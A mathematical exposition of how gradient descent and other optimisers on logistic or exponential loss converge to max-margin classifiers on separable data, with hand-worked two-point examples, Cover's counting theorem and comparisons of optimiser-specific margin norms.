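# Implicit bias of logistic-loss training in overparameterized linear classifiers: interpolation, decision boundaries and the role of the loss

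## What is being minimised, and when can every training label be fitted?

A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of an input's features and uses its sign to predict one of two classes. If the input is a vector x of d numerical features and the classifier is a vector w of d weights, this sum is the score w·x = w_1x_1 + … + w_dx_d. The prediction is +1 when the score is positive and −1 when it is negative. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average of a chosen loss function over n labelled examples. The loss on an example is small when its score and label agree well. Training with the logistic loss is called logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The multi-class form of this loss, cross-entropy, is the usual choice for training neural networks.

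When the examples far outnumber the features, the logistic loss normally has a single best w. When there are at least as many features as examples (the overparameterized case), infinitely many w usually label the whole training set correctly. The loss then has no minimiser, so the training algorithm determines which classifier is learned. Implicit bias is an algorithm's tendency to reach one solution among many that fit the data equally well, without a penalty that favours it. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that under gradient descent on the logistic loss, the direction of w converges to that of the max-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. Their theorem assumes that some linear classifier labels every training example correctly.

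### Signed examples, margins and the risk

Let y_i = +1 or −1 be the label of example i, x_i its feature vector, and z_i = y_i x_i the signed example. The prediction on example i is correct exactly when w·z_i > 0, so one condition covers both labels. For example, the input (2,1) with label +1 and the input (−2,−1) with label −1 have the same signed example, (2,1), and therefore impose the same condition on w.

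The margin of example i is w·z_i. Doubling w doubles every margin but changes no prediction. Dividing the margin by the length |w| removes this effect and gives the normalised margin, which is the distance from x_i to the decision boundary, with a minus sign if the example is on the wrong side.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs with w·x = 0, so it always passes through the origin. Adding a constant feature of 1 to every input allows the boundary to have an offset. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) gives this construction for general feature maps.

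The quantity that training lowers is the empirical logistic risk, the average of the logistic loss over the training set:

L(w) = (1/n) Σ_i log(1 + e^(−w·z_i)).

Freund, Grigas and Mazumder (2018), in *Condition Number Analysis of Logistic Regression*, derive the logistic loss from a probability model. Suppose an input x has label +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)). Then an example with margin m has its actual label with probability 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and the negative logarithm of that probability is the loss, log(1 + e^(−m)). Minimising L is therefore maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the w that makes the observed labels most probable.

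### Four losses

Each of the four losses compared here depends on an example only through its margin m.

| Loss | Formula | Slope in m | m = −1 | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−m)) | −1/(1 + e^m) | 1.313 | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.127 | 0.0067 |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | −e^(−m) | 2.718 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.135 | 0.0067 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | −1 below m = 1, 0 above | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
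| Squared | (1 − m)^2 | −2(1 − m) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 16 |

The logistic and exponential losses are nearly equal when m is large. Both losses and their slopes shrink like e^(−m), a property called an exponential tail, and *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) still treats these two as the standard exponential-tail losses. They differ on badly misclassified examples because the logistic slope never gets steeper than −1, while the exponential slope steepens without limit.

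The hinge loss is exactly zero for m ≥ 1. The squared loss is the regression loss (w·x_i − y_i)^2, rewritten using y_i^2 = 1. It rises again beyond m = 1, so a correctly classified example with margin 2 has the same loss as an example on the decision boundary. Partly for that reason, the convention is to train classifiers with the logistic or hinge loss and keep the squared loss for regression, according to *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues, 2020), although the paper cites experiments in which the squared loss does about as well.

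Gradient descent starts from some w, often zero, and at each step subtracts from w a small multiple η (the step size) of the gradient of the risk. For a loss ℓ with slope ℓ′ the step is

w ← w − (η/n) Σ_i ℓ′(w·z_i) z_i,

which means that a loss with negative slope everywhere adds a positive amount of every signed example at every step, and adds most of those with the steepest slope.

### Three things that go by the name of fitting

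In the weakest sense, w fits the training data if every margin is positive, however small. Such a w is said to separate the data, and data that some w separates are called linearly separable. If w separates the data, so does every vector close enough to w, so with two or more features, infinitely many directions separate the data.

A second sense is that the loss tends to zero along a sequence of classifiers, such as those produced by successive steps of gradient descent. No single classifier in the sequence has zero logistic loss. The two senses are closely linked because an example with margin zero or less has logistic loss of at least log 2, which keeps the average loss at (log 2)/n or above. Any w with average loss below (log 2)/n therefore labels every training example correctly.

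Label interpolation is much stricter than separation. It requires every score to equal its label, w·x_i = y_i, or a common multiple of it, so the signed examples all have the same margin. Interpolation with a positive multiple implies separation, but separation allows the margins to differ. Muthukumar and colleagues accordingly note that separating solutions are even more plentiful than interpolating ones. The literature uses the term "interpolation" loosely. For example, *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) counts the limit of gradient descent on the logistic loss as an interpolating estimator, though its margins need not be equal.

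The decision boundary is the line where the margin is 0 and the predicted label changes, so a training point on it has no definite predicted label. The margin line is where the margin is 1, so a training point on it is classified correctly with some room to spare. Both are planes or hyperplanes when d is above 2. Separation puts all signed examples strictly on the positive side of the decision boundary, while label interpolation, scaled so that w·x_i = y_i, puts them all exactly on the margin line.

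### When every labelling is separable

Stack the feature vectors as the rows of an n × d matrix X, and the labels as a vector y. Suppose the feature vectors are linearly independent, which requires d ≥ n. Then the n × n matrix XX^T is invertible: if XX^T a = 0 for some a, then |X^T a|^2 = a^T XX^T a = 0, so X^T a = 0, and independence forces a = 0. One can therefore form

w = X^T(XX^T)^(−1)y,

and multiplying by X gives Xw = y. Every score equals its label and every margin equals 1. The argument never uses the values of the labels, so it works for all 2^n labellings, including random and deliberately wrong ones. Wu and colleagues prove separability in the overparameterized case with this same formula.

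The w in the formula is also the minimum-norm interpolator, the shortest solution of Xw = y. Any other solution has the form w + u with Xu = 0. Because w is a combination of the rows of X, it is orthogonal to u, so |w + u|^2 = |w|^2 + |u|^2. Gradient descent on the squared loss, started at zero with a small enough step size, converges to w, because each step adds a combination of the rows of X and w is the only interpolator of that form.

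Linear independence is both sufficient and necessary for every labelling to be separable. To see that it is necessary, suppose c_1x_1 + … + c_nx_n = 0 with some c_i nonzero, and label each example with the sign of its c_i (either label will do where c_i = 0). Then Σ_i |c_i| z_i = 0, so Σ_i |c_i| (w·z_i) = 0 for every w, and the margins w·z_i cannot all be positive.

Having more features than data points does not guarantee strict separation, because the feature vectors can still be linearly dependent. For example, take d = 3 and n = 2, with x_1 = (1,0,0) labelled +1 and x_2 = (2,0,0) labelled −1. The second margin is always −2 times the first, so they cannot both be positive. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) describes any dataset with n < d as linearly separated because its points do not span the whole space. This only shows that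 some non-zero w is orthogonal to all the points, which gives margins of exactly zero, whereas strict separation requires positive margins. If the features are drawn from a continuous distribution on the whole space, the data are strictly separable with probability one whenever n ≤ d, because the feature vectors are then linearly independent with probability one.

### Cover's count

Some labellings remain separable when n exceeds d, and a classical theorem gives their exact number. It needs the points to be in general position, meaning that every set of d or fewer feature vectors is linearly independent. Let C(n,d) be the number of separable labellings of n such points. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives the short proof by induction. Add one point to the n already there. If some separating boundary for a labelling of the old points can pass exactly through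 the new point, a slight tilt puts the new point on either side, and the labelling extends in two ways. Otherwise it extends in one way only. Forcing the boundary through a given point costs one degree of freedom, so C(n,d−1) labellings extend in two ways, and

C(n+1,d) = C(n,d) + C(n,d−1).

A single point has two separable labellings, C(1,d) = 2, and repeated use of the recursion yields

C(n,d) = 2 Σ_{k=0}^{d−1} (n−1 choose k).

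If each point's label is chosen by a fair coin toss, the probability that the labels are separable is C(n,d)/2^n, which equals the probability of at most d−1 heads in n−1 tosses. When n = 2d, there are 2d−1 tosses, so either at most d−1 are heads or at most d−1 are tails, but not both. These two outcomes are equally likely, so the probability is one half. Cover (1964) concluded in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* that a linear threshold device has a natural capacity of two random patterns per adjustable weight.

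Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, credit the geometry behind the formula to the nineteenth-century mathematician Schläfli, who counted the regions into which hyperplanes through the origin cut space, and the probabilistic version to Wendel. In Wendel's version, the points are random and the labels may be fixed, provided the distribution of the points is symmetric about the origin.

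With d = 10 features, random labels are always separable up to n = 10. At n = 11, only 2 of the 2,048 labellings fail, because the 11 vectors satisfy one linear relation and the only inseparable labellings are the signs of its coefficients and the reverse of those signs. The chance of separability is 91% at n = 15, 50% at n = 20 and 3% at n = 30. The drop is steeper in higher dimensions. With d = 100 and n = 150, the same ratio as d = 10 and n = 15, the chance is above 99.99%. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) gives the limit for large d, where the probability jumps from 0 to 1 as d/n rises past one half.

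When n is between d and 2d, random labels are therefore more likely than not to be separable, but label interpolation is usually impossible because w·x_i = y_i is a system of n equations in fewer than n unknowns. For three points in the plane, six of the eight labellings are separable, but the three scores can equal the three labels only by coincidence. Candès and Sur (2020), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, show that Cover's threshold moves when the labels depend on the features.

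### Why the logistic risk has no minimiser

Let v be any vector that separates the data. As c grows, each margin c(v·z_i) of the scaled vector cv tends to infinity, so each term log(1 + e^(−c v·z_i)) tends to zero, and so does L(cv). Since L(w) is strictly positive at every finite w, the infimum of the risk is 0 and no w attains it.

The gradient gives a second proof, the one that Soudry and colleagues use. At any finite w,

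v·∇L(w) = (1/n) Σ_i ℓ′(w·z_i)(v·z_i),

a sum of negative terms, because the logistic slope ℓ′ is negative everywhere and every v·z_i is positive. The gradient is thus never zero, and gradient descent has nowhere to come to rest. With a fixed and sufficiently small step size, the loss tends to zero, the length of w tends to infinity, and so does every margin. Both proofs carry over to the exponential loss, though the step-size condition for gradient descent then depends on the starting point.

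Statisticians describe this by saying that the maximum likelihood estimate does not exist. Data that are only partly separable have no finite minimiser either. A finite minimiser does exist when the classes overlap, meaning that every non-zero w gives at least one example a negative margin. Freund and colleagues show that this minimiser is unique and that its length is at most log 2 divided by a measure of how far the data are from separable.

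In regression with linearly independent feature vectors, by contrast, the squared loss reaches zero at a finite w, and its minimisers are all the solutions of Xw = y. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that for separable classification the meaningful object is the limiting direction of w, since multiplying a separator by a large constant lowers the loss and leaves the classifier unchanged. The infimum does not single out a direction, because the loss tends to zero along every separating direction. Freund and colleagues remark that, in this sense, all linear separators are equally good under the logistic loss.

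### The max-margin classifier

One way to single out a separator is to maximise the smallest normalised margin. The hard-margin support vector machine (SVM) does this through an equivalent problem that is easier to solve:

minimise ½|w|^2 subject to w·z_i ≥ 1 for every i.

To see the equivalence, take a direction of length 1 whose smallest margin is γ > 0. The shortest multiple of it that satisfies the constraints has length 1/γ, so the shortest feasible w points in the direction with the largest γ. Its solution is the max-margin classifier. (If one of the features is the constant 1, the length of w includes the offset, and Soudry and colleagues point out that the result then differs from the textbook SVM, which leaves the offset out of the length.)

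The problem has a companion, its dual, with one weight α_i per training example. Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2020), in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions*, state it in a form that becomes, in signed examples,

maximise Σ_i α_i − ½|Σ_i α_i z_i|^2 subject to α_i ≥ 0 for every i.

The solutions of the two problems are related by w = Σ_i α_i z_i, where the z_i are the signed examples and the α_i are their weights. Such a w is the max-margin classifier if every weight is non-negative, every margin is at least 1, and every example with a margin above 1 has weight zero.

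These optimality conditions are easy to verify on small data, and a few lines show that they suffice. Let w and the weights α satisfy them, and let v be any competitor with v·z_i ≥ 1 for all i. Then

w·v = Σ_i α_i (z_i·v) ≥ Σ_i α_i = Σ_i α_i (z_i·w) = |w|^2,

where the second equality holds because α_i is zero wherever z_i·w differs from 1. Since w·v is at most |w||v|, the competitor is at least as long as w, and it has the same length only if it is w.

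A support vector is a training example that lies on the margin line of the max-margin classifier, w·z_i = 1. Hsu and colleagues identify the support vectors with the examples of positive weight. The two descriptions agree except on degenerate data, where an example can lie on the margin line with weight zero. Soudry and colleagues prove that such datasets have measure zero, so features drawn from a continuous distribution produce them with probability zero.

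### Datasets A and B

Two small datasets make all of this checkable by hand. Each consists of two signed examples in the plane:

- Dataset A: z_1 = (1,0) and z_2 = (2,1).
- Dataset B: z_1 = (1,0) and z_2 = (0.5,1).

In both, the two vectors are linearly independent, so the data are separable and label interpolation is possible. With two equations in two unknowns there is just one w with both margins equal to 1, and it is automatically the shortest. (A third feature that is always zero would bring back infinitely many interpolators, and the shortest of them would be the same w with a zero appended.)

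In A, the equations w_1 = 1 and 2w_1 + w_2 = 1 give the interpolator (1,−1). The max-margin classifier is (1,0). Its margins are 1 and 2, and it equals 1·z_1 + 0·z_2, so the weights α = (1,0) meet every optimality condition. Only z_1 is a support vector.

The interpolator is also a combination of the signed examples, (1,−1) = 3z_1 − z_2, but its second weight is negative. The max-margin classifier leaves z_2 at margin 2, while interpolation requires subtracting some of z_2 to reduce its margin to 1, even though z_2 is already classified correctly. *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features* (2021) shows that the two problems have identical duals except that the SVM requires nonnegative weights, α_i ≥ 0.

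In B, the equations w_1 = 1 and 0.5w_1 + w_2 = 1 have the solution w = (1,0.5), which equals 0.75z_1 + 0.5z_2, so α = (0.75,0.5). Both entries of α are positive and both margins are 1, so the optimality conditions hold and the interpolator is also the max-margin classifier.

| Dataset and classifier | w | Weights on z_1, z_2 | Margins | Length of w | Smallest normalised margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
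| A, max-margin | (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A, interpolator | (1, −1) | 3, −1 | 1, 1 | 1.414 | 0.707 |
| B, both | (1, 0.5) | 0.75, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 1.118 | 0.894 |

On dataset A, the logistic risk also approaches zero as the weights grow. Along the multiples c(1,0), the risk is the average of log(1 + e^(−c)) and log(1 + e^(−2c)), which is 0.220 at c = 1, 0.0034 at c = 5 and 0.00002 at c = 10. Both training predictions are correct at all three values. The multiples of (1,−1) also separate the data, and the risk falls to zero along them too. The two directions can give different predictions on new inputs. For example, the input (1,2) has score 1 under the max-margin classifier (1,0) and score −1 under the interpolator (1,−1), so the predicted classes are +1 and −1 respectively.

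## Which separating classifier does gradient descent approach?

From any starting point, gradient descent on the logistic loss turns towards the max-margin classifier. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues assumes that the data are linearly separable and that the loss is positive, strictly decreasing to zero and smooth, meaning that its slope changes at a bounded rate. The slope must also have an exponential tail, and it must not fade to zero for very negative margins. Then, with a fixed and sufficiently small step size, the weights after t steps are

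w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the max-margin classifier, log is the natural logarithm and ρ(t) is a residual. For almost all datasets the residual stays bounded. For the rest it grows no faster than log log t. In both cases log t outgrows it, so w(t)/|w(t)| converges to ŵ/|ŵ|.

The logistic loss meets these conditions. The exponential loss is not smooth at very negative margins, but the conclusion still holds if the step size is less than 1 divided by the initial summed loss.

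### Why the nearest examples take over

The mechanism is easiest to follow with the exponential loss. Each step adds every signed example z_i to w with a positive coefficient proportional to e^(−w·z_i). On separable data all margins grow without limit, so the coefficients all shrink to zero, but at very different speeds.

Suppose the direction of w settles to some u, so that w is roughly g·u with g growing. The pull of example i is then roughly e^(−g u·z_i). If u·z_1 = 1 and u·z_2 = 1.5, the second example's pull is e^(−0.5g) times the first's, which is 8% at g = 5 and 0.005% at g = 20. In the long run, only the examples with the smallest margin contribute noticeably to the gradient.

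The weight vector w is its starting value plus the sum of all the steps. The starting value is fixed while w grows without limit, so its effect on the direction of w vanishes. The effect of the examples with larger margins vanishes too, which leaves u as a non-negative combination of the smallest-margin examples. When u is rescaled so that the smallest margin equals 1, it satisfies the optimality conditions of the hard-margin SVM, so it is ŵ.

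The logarithmic growth of w follows from the same argument. If w = gŵ, the support vectors' contributions to the gradient are proportional to e^(−g), so g grows at a rate proportional to e^(−g). The solution of dg/dt = e^(−g) is log t plus a term that becomes negligible.

This argument assumes that the direction has a limit, which is the hard part. For the exponential loss, Soudry and colleagues have a short proof that avoids the assumption. It uses gradient flow, the continuous-time version of gradient descent in which w moves with velocity minus the gradient, on the sum of the losses. Suppose every support vector has a positive weight α_i in ŵ = Σ_i α_i z_i and the support vectors are linearly independent, as they are for almost every dataset. Then some vector w̃ satisfies e^(−w̃·z_i) = α_i for every support vector. Let r(t) = w(t) − ŵ log t − w̃, and write q_i = r·z_i and m_i = ŵ·z_i.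 Differentiating gives

½ d|r|²/dt = (1/t) Σ_support α_i (e^(−q_i) − 1) q_i + Σ_others t^(−m_i) e^(−w̃·z_i) q_i e^(−q_i).

The first sum is never positive, because e^(−q) − 1 and q always have opposite signs. In the second sum, q e^(−q) is below 1, and every m_i is above 1 because these examples are not support vectors. The second sum is therefore at most a constant times t^(−θ) for some θ > 1, which has a finite integral from t = 1 to infinity. So |r| is bounded, and w(t) stays within a bounded distance of ŵ log t. The proof for ordinary gradient descent and for the logistic loss has the same structure, with extra error terms whose sum is finite.

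### Dataset A by hand

Dataset A has z_1 = (1,0) and z_2 = (2,1), and its max-margin classifier is (1,0). Gradient flow on the summed exponential loss e^(−w_1) + e^(−2w_1−w_2) obeys

dw_1/dt = e^(−w_1) + 2e^(−2w_1−w_2),
dw_2/dt = e^(−2w_1−w_2).

At the starting point w = (0,0), both pulls equal 1, so the initial velocity is z_1 + z_2 = (3,1), about 18 degrees from the max-margin direction.

Let s = w_1 + w_2. This is the amount by which the margin of z_2 exceeds the margin of z_1, so the pull of z_2 is e^(−s) times that of z_1. Adding the two equations gives ds/dt = e^(−w_1)(1 + 3e^(−s)), while dw_2/dt = e^(−w_1)e^(−s). Dividing one by the other removes time:

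dw_2/ds = e^(−s)/(1 + 3e^(−s)).

The right-hand side is the derivative of −(1/3) log(1 + 3e^(−s)). Since w_2 = 0 when s = 0,

w_2 = (1/3)[log 4 − log(1 + 3e^(−s))].

Multiplying the first coordinate's equation by e^(w_1) gives d(e^(w_1))/dt = 1 + 2e^(−s). The right side lies between 1 and 3, so e^(w_1) lies between 1 + t and 1 + 3t, and w_1 grows like log t. Hence s tends to infinity and w_2 converges to (log 4)/3 ≈ 0.462. Since w_2 stays bounded as w_1 grows without limit, the direction tends to (1,0).

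Both examples move the weights at first, but z_1 increasingly dominates. When s = 3, the weights are about (2.58, 0.42), the margins are 2.58 and 5.58, and the pull of z_2 is 5% of the pull of z_1. By then, almost all of the second coordinate's growth is over. Averaging the losses instead of summing them halves the speed at which the weights move but doesn't change the curve they follow.

### What the residual depends on

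The limit 0.462 is not a property of dataset A alone. From a general starting point the same integration gives a limit for w_2 of

w_2(0) + (1/3) log(1 + 3e^(−s(0))),

which is 5.007 for a start at (0,5). The weights then tend to a different parallel line, although their direction still tends to (1,0). The support vector z_1 has no second component, so once z_2 has faded nothing is left to move w_2.

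If the support vectors span the data, this freedom disappears. Soudry and colleagues show that for almost all such datasets the residual converges to a vector w̃ that solves

η e^(−w̃·z_i) = α_i for every support vector,

where η is the step size and the loss is a sum (for an average, replace η by η/n). The starting point then matters only through any component of w(0) orthogonal to all the data, which gradient descent never changes. In dataset B, with z_1 = (1,0) and z_2 = (0.5,1), both examples are support vectors, with weights 0.75 and 0.5. For gradient flow on the summed exponential loss the factor η drops out, so w̃·z_1 = −log 0.75 and w̃·z_2 = −log 0.5, which gives w̃ ≈ (0.288, 0.549). One can check by substitution that (1,0.5) log t + w̃ solves the flow exactly. Every other start in the plane ends up on the same curve.

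The equation for w̃ also locates the trouble in degenerate datasets. If a support vector has weight α_i = 0, no finite w̃ can make e^(−w̃·z_i) equal to zero. Take the signed examples (1,0) and (1,1). The max-margin classifier is (1,0), both margins are exactly 1, and (1,0) = 1·z_1 + 0·z_2. On the exponential loss, dw_2/dw_1 = 1/(e^(w_2) + 1), and from a start at zero this integrates to

e^(w_2) + w_2 = w_1 + 1.

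So w_2 grows without limit, roughly like log w_1, which is roughly log log t. The second example never loses all its influence, because its margin exceeds the first example's by only w_2, which grows very slowly. The direction of w still tends to (1,0).

For degenerate data in general, Soudry and colleagues take the support vectors of weight zero, remove their components in the span of the other support vectors, and find the max-margin classifier of the remainder. That vector multiplies log log t. If the smaller problem is also degenerate, they repeat these steps to get a third vector, which multiplies log log log t, and so on until no zero-weight support vectors remain. In the example, the remainder is (0,1), which matches the growth of w_2.

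### A direction that forgets the start, and a path that does not

For a model that starts from previously trained weights, the limit direction can be a poor guide to what happens during training. *Ideal Paths for Approximating Logistic Gradient Descent Trajectories at Large Initialization* (Xiao and Jia, 2026) analyses gradient descent on the logistic loss from initial weights whose norm is proportional to a large number R. As R grows, the trajectory divided by R approaches a path made of finitely many straight segments.

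Gradient descent first responds mainly to any misclassified examples. At a large negative margin the logistic slope is close to −1, so each such example contributes a nearly constant vector to the update, and the weights move in a straight line until some margin reaches zero. Once no margin is negative, the examples with the smallest margin determine the velocity of the weights, which is the shortest vector in those examples' convex hull (the set of all their weighted averages).

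In Xiao and Jia's worked example, the signed examples are (2,0) and (1,2), the starting point divided by R is (−1,−0.2), and the loss weights both examples equally. The path moves along (1.5,1) until the second example is no longer misclassified, then along (1,0) to (0,0.2), where the first margin reaches zero. It then follows (2,0) until the two margins are equal, at (0.4,0.2). After that, both margins grow together as the path continues in the max-margin direction, (2,1).

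Xiao and Jia construct a case where the evaluation loss tends to zero at both ends of the path but climbs to about R/25 in the middle. Their example has a third feature that is always zero in the training data but not in the evaluation data. The theorem about the limit direction does not cover such peaks.

### The regularisation path

Statisticians usually pick one classifier by adding a penalty, for instance by minimising L(w) + (λ/2)|w|². On separable data, this penalised loss has a finite minimiser u_λ for every λ > 0, and as λ falls to zero the minimisers trace a curve called the regularisation path. Minimising L over all w of length at most B gives the same curve as B grows.

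Rosset and co-authors proved in 2004 that this path also tends to the max-margin direction. For the summed exponential loss, let γ* be the largest value that the smallest normalised margin can take. The max-margin vector of length B has loss at most n e^(−Bγ*), while any vector of length B with smallest normalised margin γ has loss at least e^(−Bγ). The minimiser's loss is no greater than the max-margin vector's, so its γ is at least γ* − (log n)/B, which approaches γ* as B grows. The argument works for any norm, and Rosset and co-authors covered the general L_p norms. At a fixed positive λ, however, the minimiser is generally not a max-margin classifier.

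Gradient descent and the penalty also agree more generally. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (Ji, Dudík and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for any convex loss that decreases strictly to zero and any data for which the risk has no minimiser, if either path converges to a direction, both converge to the same one. The proof that a limit for gradient descent implies the same limit for the penalised path uses a property of small gradient steps on a convex function: a step never increases the distance to a point whose loss is no higher than the loss after the step. The lowest-loss vector of length B is such a point as long as gradient descent remains within length B. If the regularisation path persistently pointed in a different direction, gradient descent would eventually have to move away from such a vector, which is a contradiction. An exponential tail is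 needed only to identify the shared direction as the max-margin one.

Agreement in direction leaves room for the paths to drift apart. In dataset A they do. Setting the gradient of the penalised exponential loss to zero gives λu = e^(−u·z_1) z_1 + e^(−u·z_2) z_2, and dividing its second coordinate by its first gives

u_2 = u_1/(e^(u_1+u_2) + 2).

The right-hand side tends to zero as u_1 grows, so the second coordinate rises and then returns to zero. Under gradient flow, it instead rises to 0.462 and stays there.

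| First coordinate | Second coordinate, gradient flow | Second coordinate, regularisation path | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.46 |

Gradient flow accumulates pulls over time, so the early contribution of z_2 stays in w permanently. The penalised solution is instead proportional to the current pulls only, and the pull of z_2 has become negligible.

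Wu and colleagues bound the distance between the two paths. For any convex and smooth risk, if gradient descent starts from zero and λ = 1/(ηt), the distance from w_t to u_λ is at most |w_t|/√2. It follows that the angle between them is at most 45 degrees and that |w_t| is between 0.585 and 3.415 times |u_λ|. These bounds hold at every step, not only in the limit, but they are loose for separable logistic regression, where the angle tends to zero.

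Their sharper result is that, with λ suitably matched to t, the distance between the two vectors tends to zero if the support vectors of positive weight span the data, as in dataset B. This holds even though both vectors grow without limit. Without the spanning condition, the distance can diverge. A counterexample consists of the two points (γ,0) and (γ,γ_2) with 0 < γ_2 < γ < 1, both labelled +1, which have the same degenerate pattern as (1,0) and (1,1).

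The proof by Wu and colleagues replaces the exponential loss with its logarithm, which changes the speed along each path but not its shape. For the data points (1,0) and (1,1), the logarithm of the summed loss is −w_1 + log(1 + e^(−w_2)), which has a separate term for each coordinate. Gradient flow satisfies e^(w_2) + w_2 = w_1 + 1, as before, and the regularisation path satisfies u_2(1 + e^(u_2)) = u_1. So w_2 is roughly log w_1, and at the same first coordinate u_2 is smaller by roughly log log u_1. The gap is 1.2 at a first coordinate of 100 and 2.4 at a million. It grows without bound, but too slowly to be noticeable in any real training run.

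Wu and colleagues conjecture that for separable logistic regression the distance always tends to either zero or infinity. Dataset A is a counterexample. The table uses the exponential loss, but the logistic loss behaves the same way. Under gradient descent from zero, w_2 equals η/4 after the first step and never decreases afterwards. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues implies that w_2 stays bounded, so it converges to a positive number. On the regularisation path, u_2 still tends to zero. If the two paths are matched by their first coordinates, the distance between them therefore tends to a finite, positive limit, and no other matching makes it tend to zero.

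### What an intercept changes

When a constant feature of 1 supplies an offset b, gradient descent approaches the solution of

minimise |w|² + b² subject to y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 for every i.

The b² term, which the textbook SVM lacks, can move the boundary.

With a single feature and two training inputs, −1 with label −1 and 4 with label +1, the textbook SVM puts the boundary at the midpoint, 1.5. It has w = 0.4 and b = −0.6, so w² + b² = 0.52. But w = 0.5 and b = −0.5 also satisfy both constraints, with margins 1 and 1.5, and give w² + b² = 0.5, the minimum under those constraints. Gradient descent therefore approaches a boundary at 1, nearer to the negative example, which is the only support vector.

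The limiting boundary depends on where the origin lies and on the size of the constant feature. Adding 10 to both inputs puts the boundary at 11.5, which is again the midpoint. With a constant feature K in place of 1, the penalty on the offset becomes b²/K², and for the original two inputs any K above about 1.22 restores the midpoint. Logistic regression and an SVM package can therefore produce different boundaries even when neither program has an error.

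### Other optimisers, other margins

So far, the length of w has meant its Euclidean length, or L2 norm. That choice comes from gradient descent, because the gradient step lowers the loss more, to first order, than any other step of the same Euclidean length. Measuring step length with a different norm changes which step is steepest.

With a single signed example, z = (2,1), gradient descent from zero adds multiples of (2,1) to the weights. Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the steepest slope, which here is always the first. Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of its slope. All three drive the loss to zero, but each maximises the margin relative to a different norm. Gradient descent does so for the L2 norm, coordinate descent for the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute weights), and sign descent for the L∞ norm (the largest absolute weight).

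| Method | Direction reached on z = (2,1) | Norm in the margin | Score of the new input (−1, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | L2 | −0.5 |
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | L1 | −1 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | L∞ | 0.5 |

The last column shows that the choice can flip a prediction.

The oldest case is AdaBoost, a coordinate-descent method from the 1990s that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. It minimizes the exponential loss and, with small enough steps, converges to the maximum L1 margin. Gradient descent keeps its L2 bias with ordinary momentum or random mini-batches. Soudry and colleagues observed this for momentum in experiments, and a later proof established it for mini-batches.

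Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks, keeps running averages of the gradient and its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second, separately for each weight. When the gradient changes slowly, this ratio is close to +1 or −1, so Adam behaves much like sign descent. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) proves that Adam approaches the maximum L∞ margin when run on the full training set with suitably decreasing step sizes.

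The proof by Zhang and colleagues omits the small constant, typically 10^(−8), that real implementations add to the denominator to prevent division by zero. Earlier work had shown that Adam with this constant converges to the L2 max-margin classifier. The gradients eventually become so small that the constant dominates the denominator, and dividing every coordinate by the same number is just gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues reply that training seldom runs that long, and their simulations with the constant included agree with the L∞ result. Both theorems are correct, but the L∞ result is probably the better guide for a run of realistic length, even though it gives the wrong limit for Adam as implemented.

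Adam's bias also depends on batch size. When Adam processes one example at a time, its denominator accumulates the squares of single-example gradients, which can differ greatly from the square of the average gradient. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) constructs datasets in which all the features of an example have the same absolute value, such as (2,2,2,−2). The denominator is then nearly the same for every weight, so it rescales the step but hardly changes its direction, and Adam converges to the L2 max-margin classifier if the loss tends to zero and the step sizes decay suitably. On ten random Gaussian points in 50 dimensions, one-example Adam converged to neither the L2 nor the L∞ max-margin classifier, though it came closer to the L2 one than full-batch Adam did. Signum, a sign-based method with momentum, keeps its L∞ bias at every batch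 size if the momentum parameter is close enough to 1.

Muon is an optimiser that has attracted attention for training large language models. In its ideal form, it orthogonalises the gradient of a weight matrix, replacing every non-zero singular value with 1. This is steepest descent in the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) showed that ideal Muon maximises the margin relative to that norm. Gradient descent on a matrix maximises the margin relative to the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

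Practical Muon only approximates orthogonalisation. It divides the gradient by its Frobenius norm plus a constant ε, usually 10^(−7), and then applies a polynomial to the singular values five times. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) proves that this version loses the spectral bias. As the gradient G tends to zero, G/(|G| + ε) is approximately G/ε, and the repeated polynomial acts approximately as multiplication by a constant. The update is then a gradient step plus an error of order |G|². These errors have a finite sum, so the weights stay within a bounded distance of a gradient-descent path and share its Frobenius max-margin direction.

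The theorem applies only to very small steps. For the logistic loss without momentum, at the default settings, the step size can be at most about 8 × 10^(−10) when the largest example has length 1. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the theorem does not establish what happens at larger steps.

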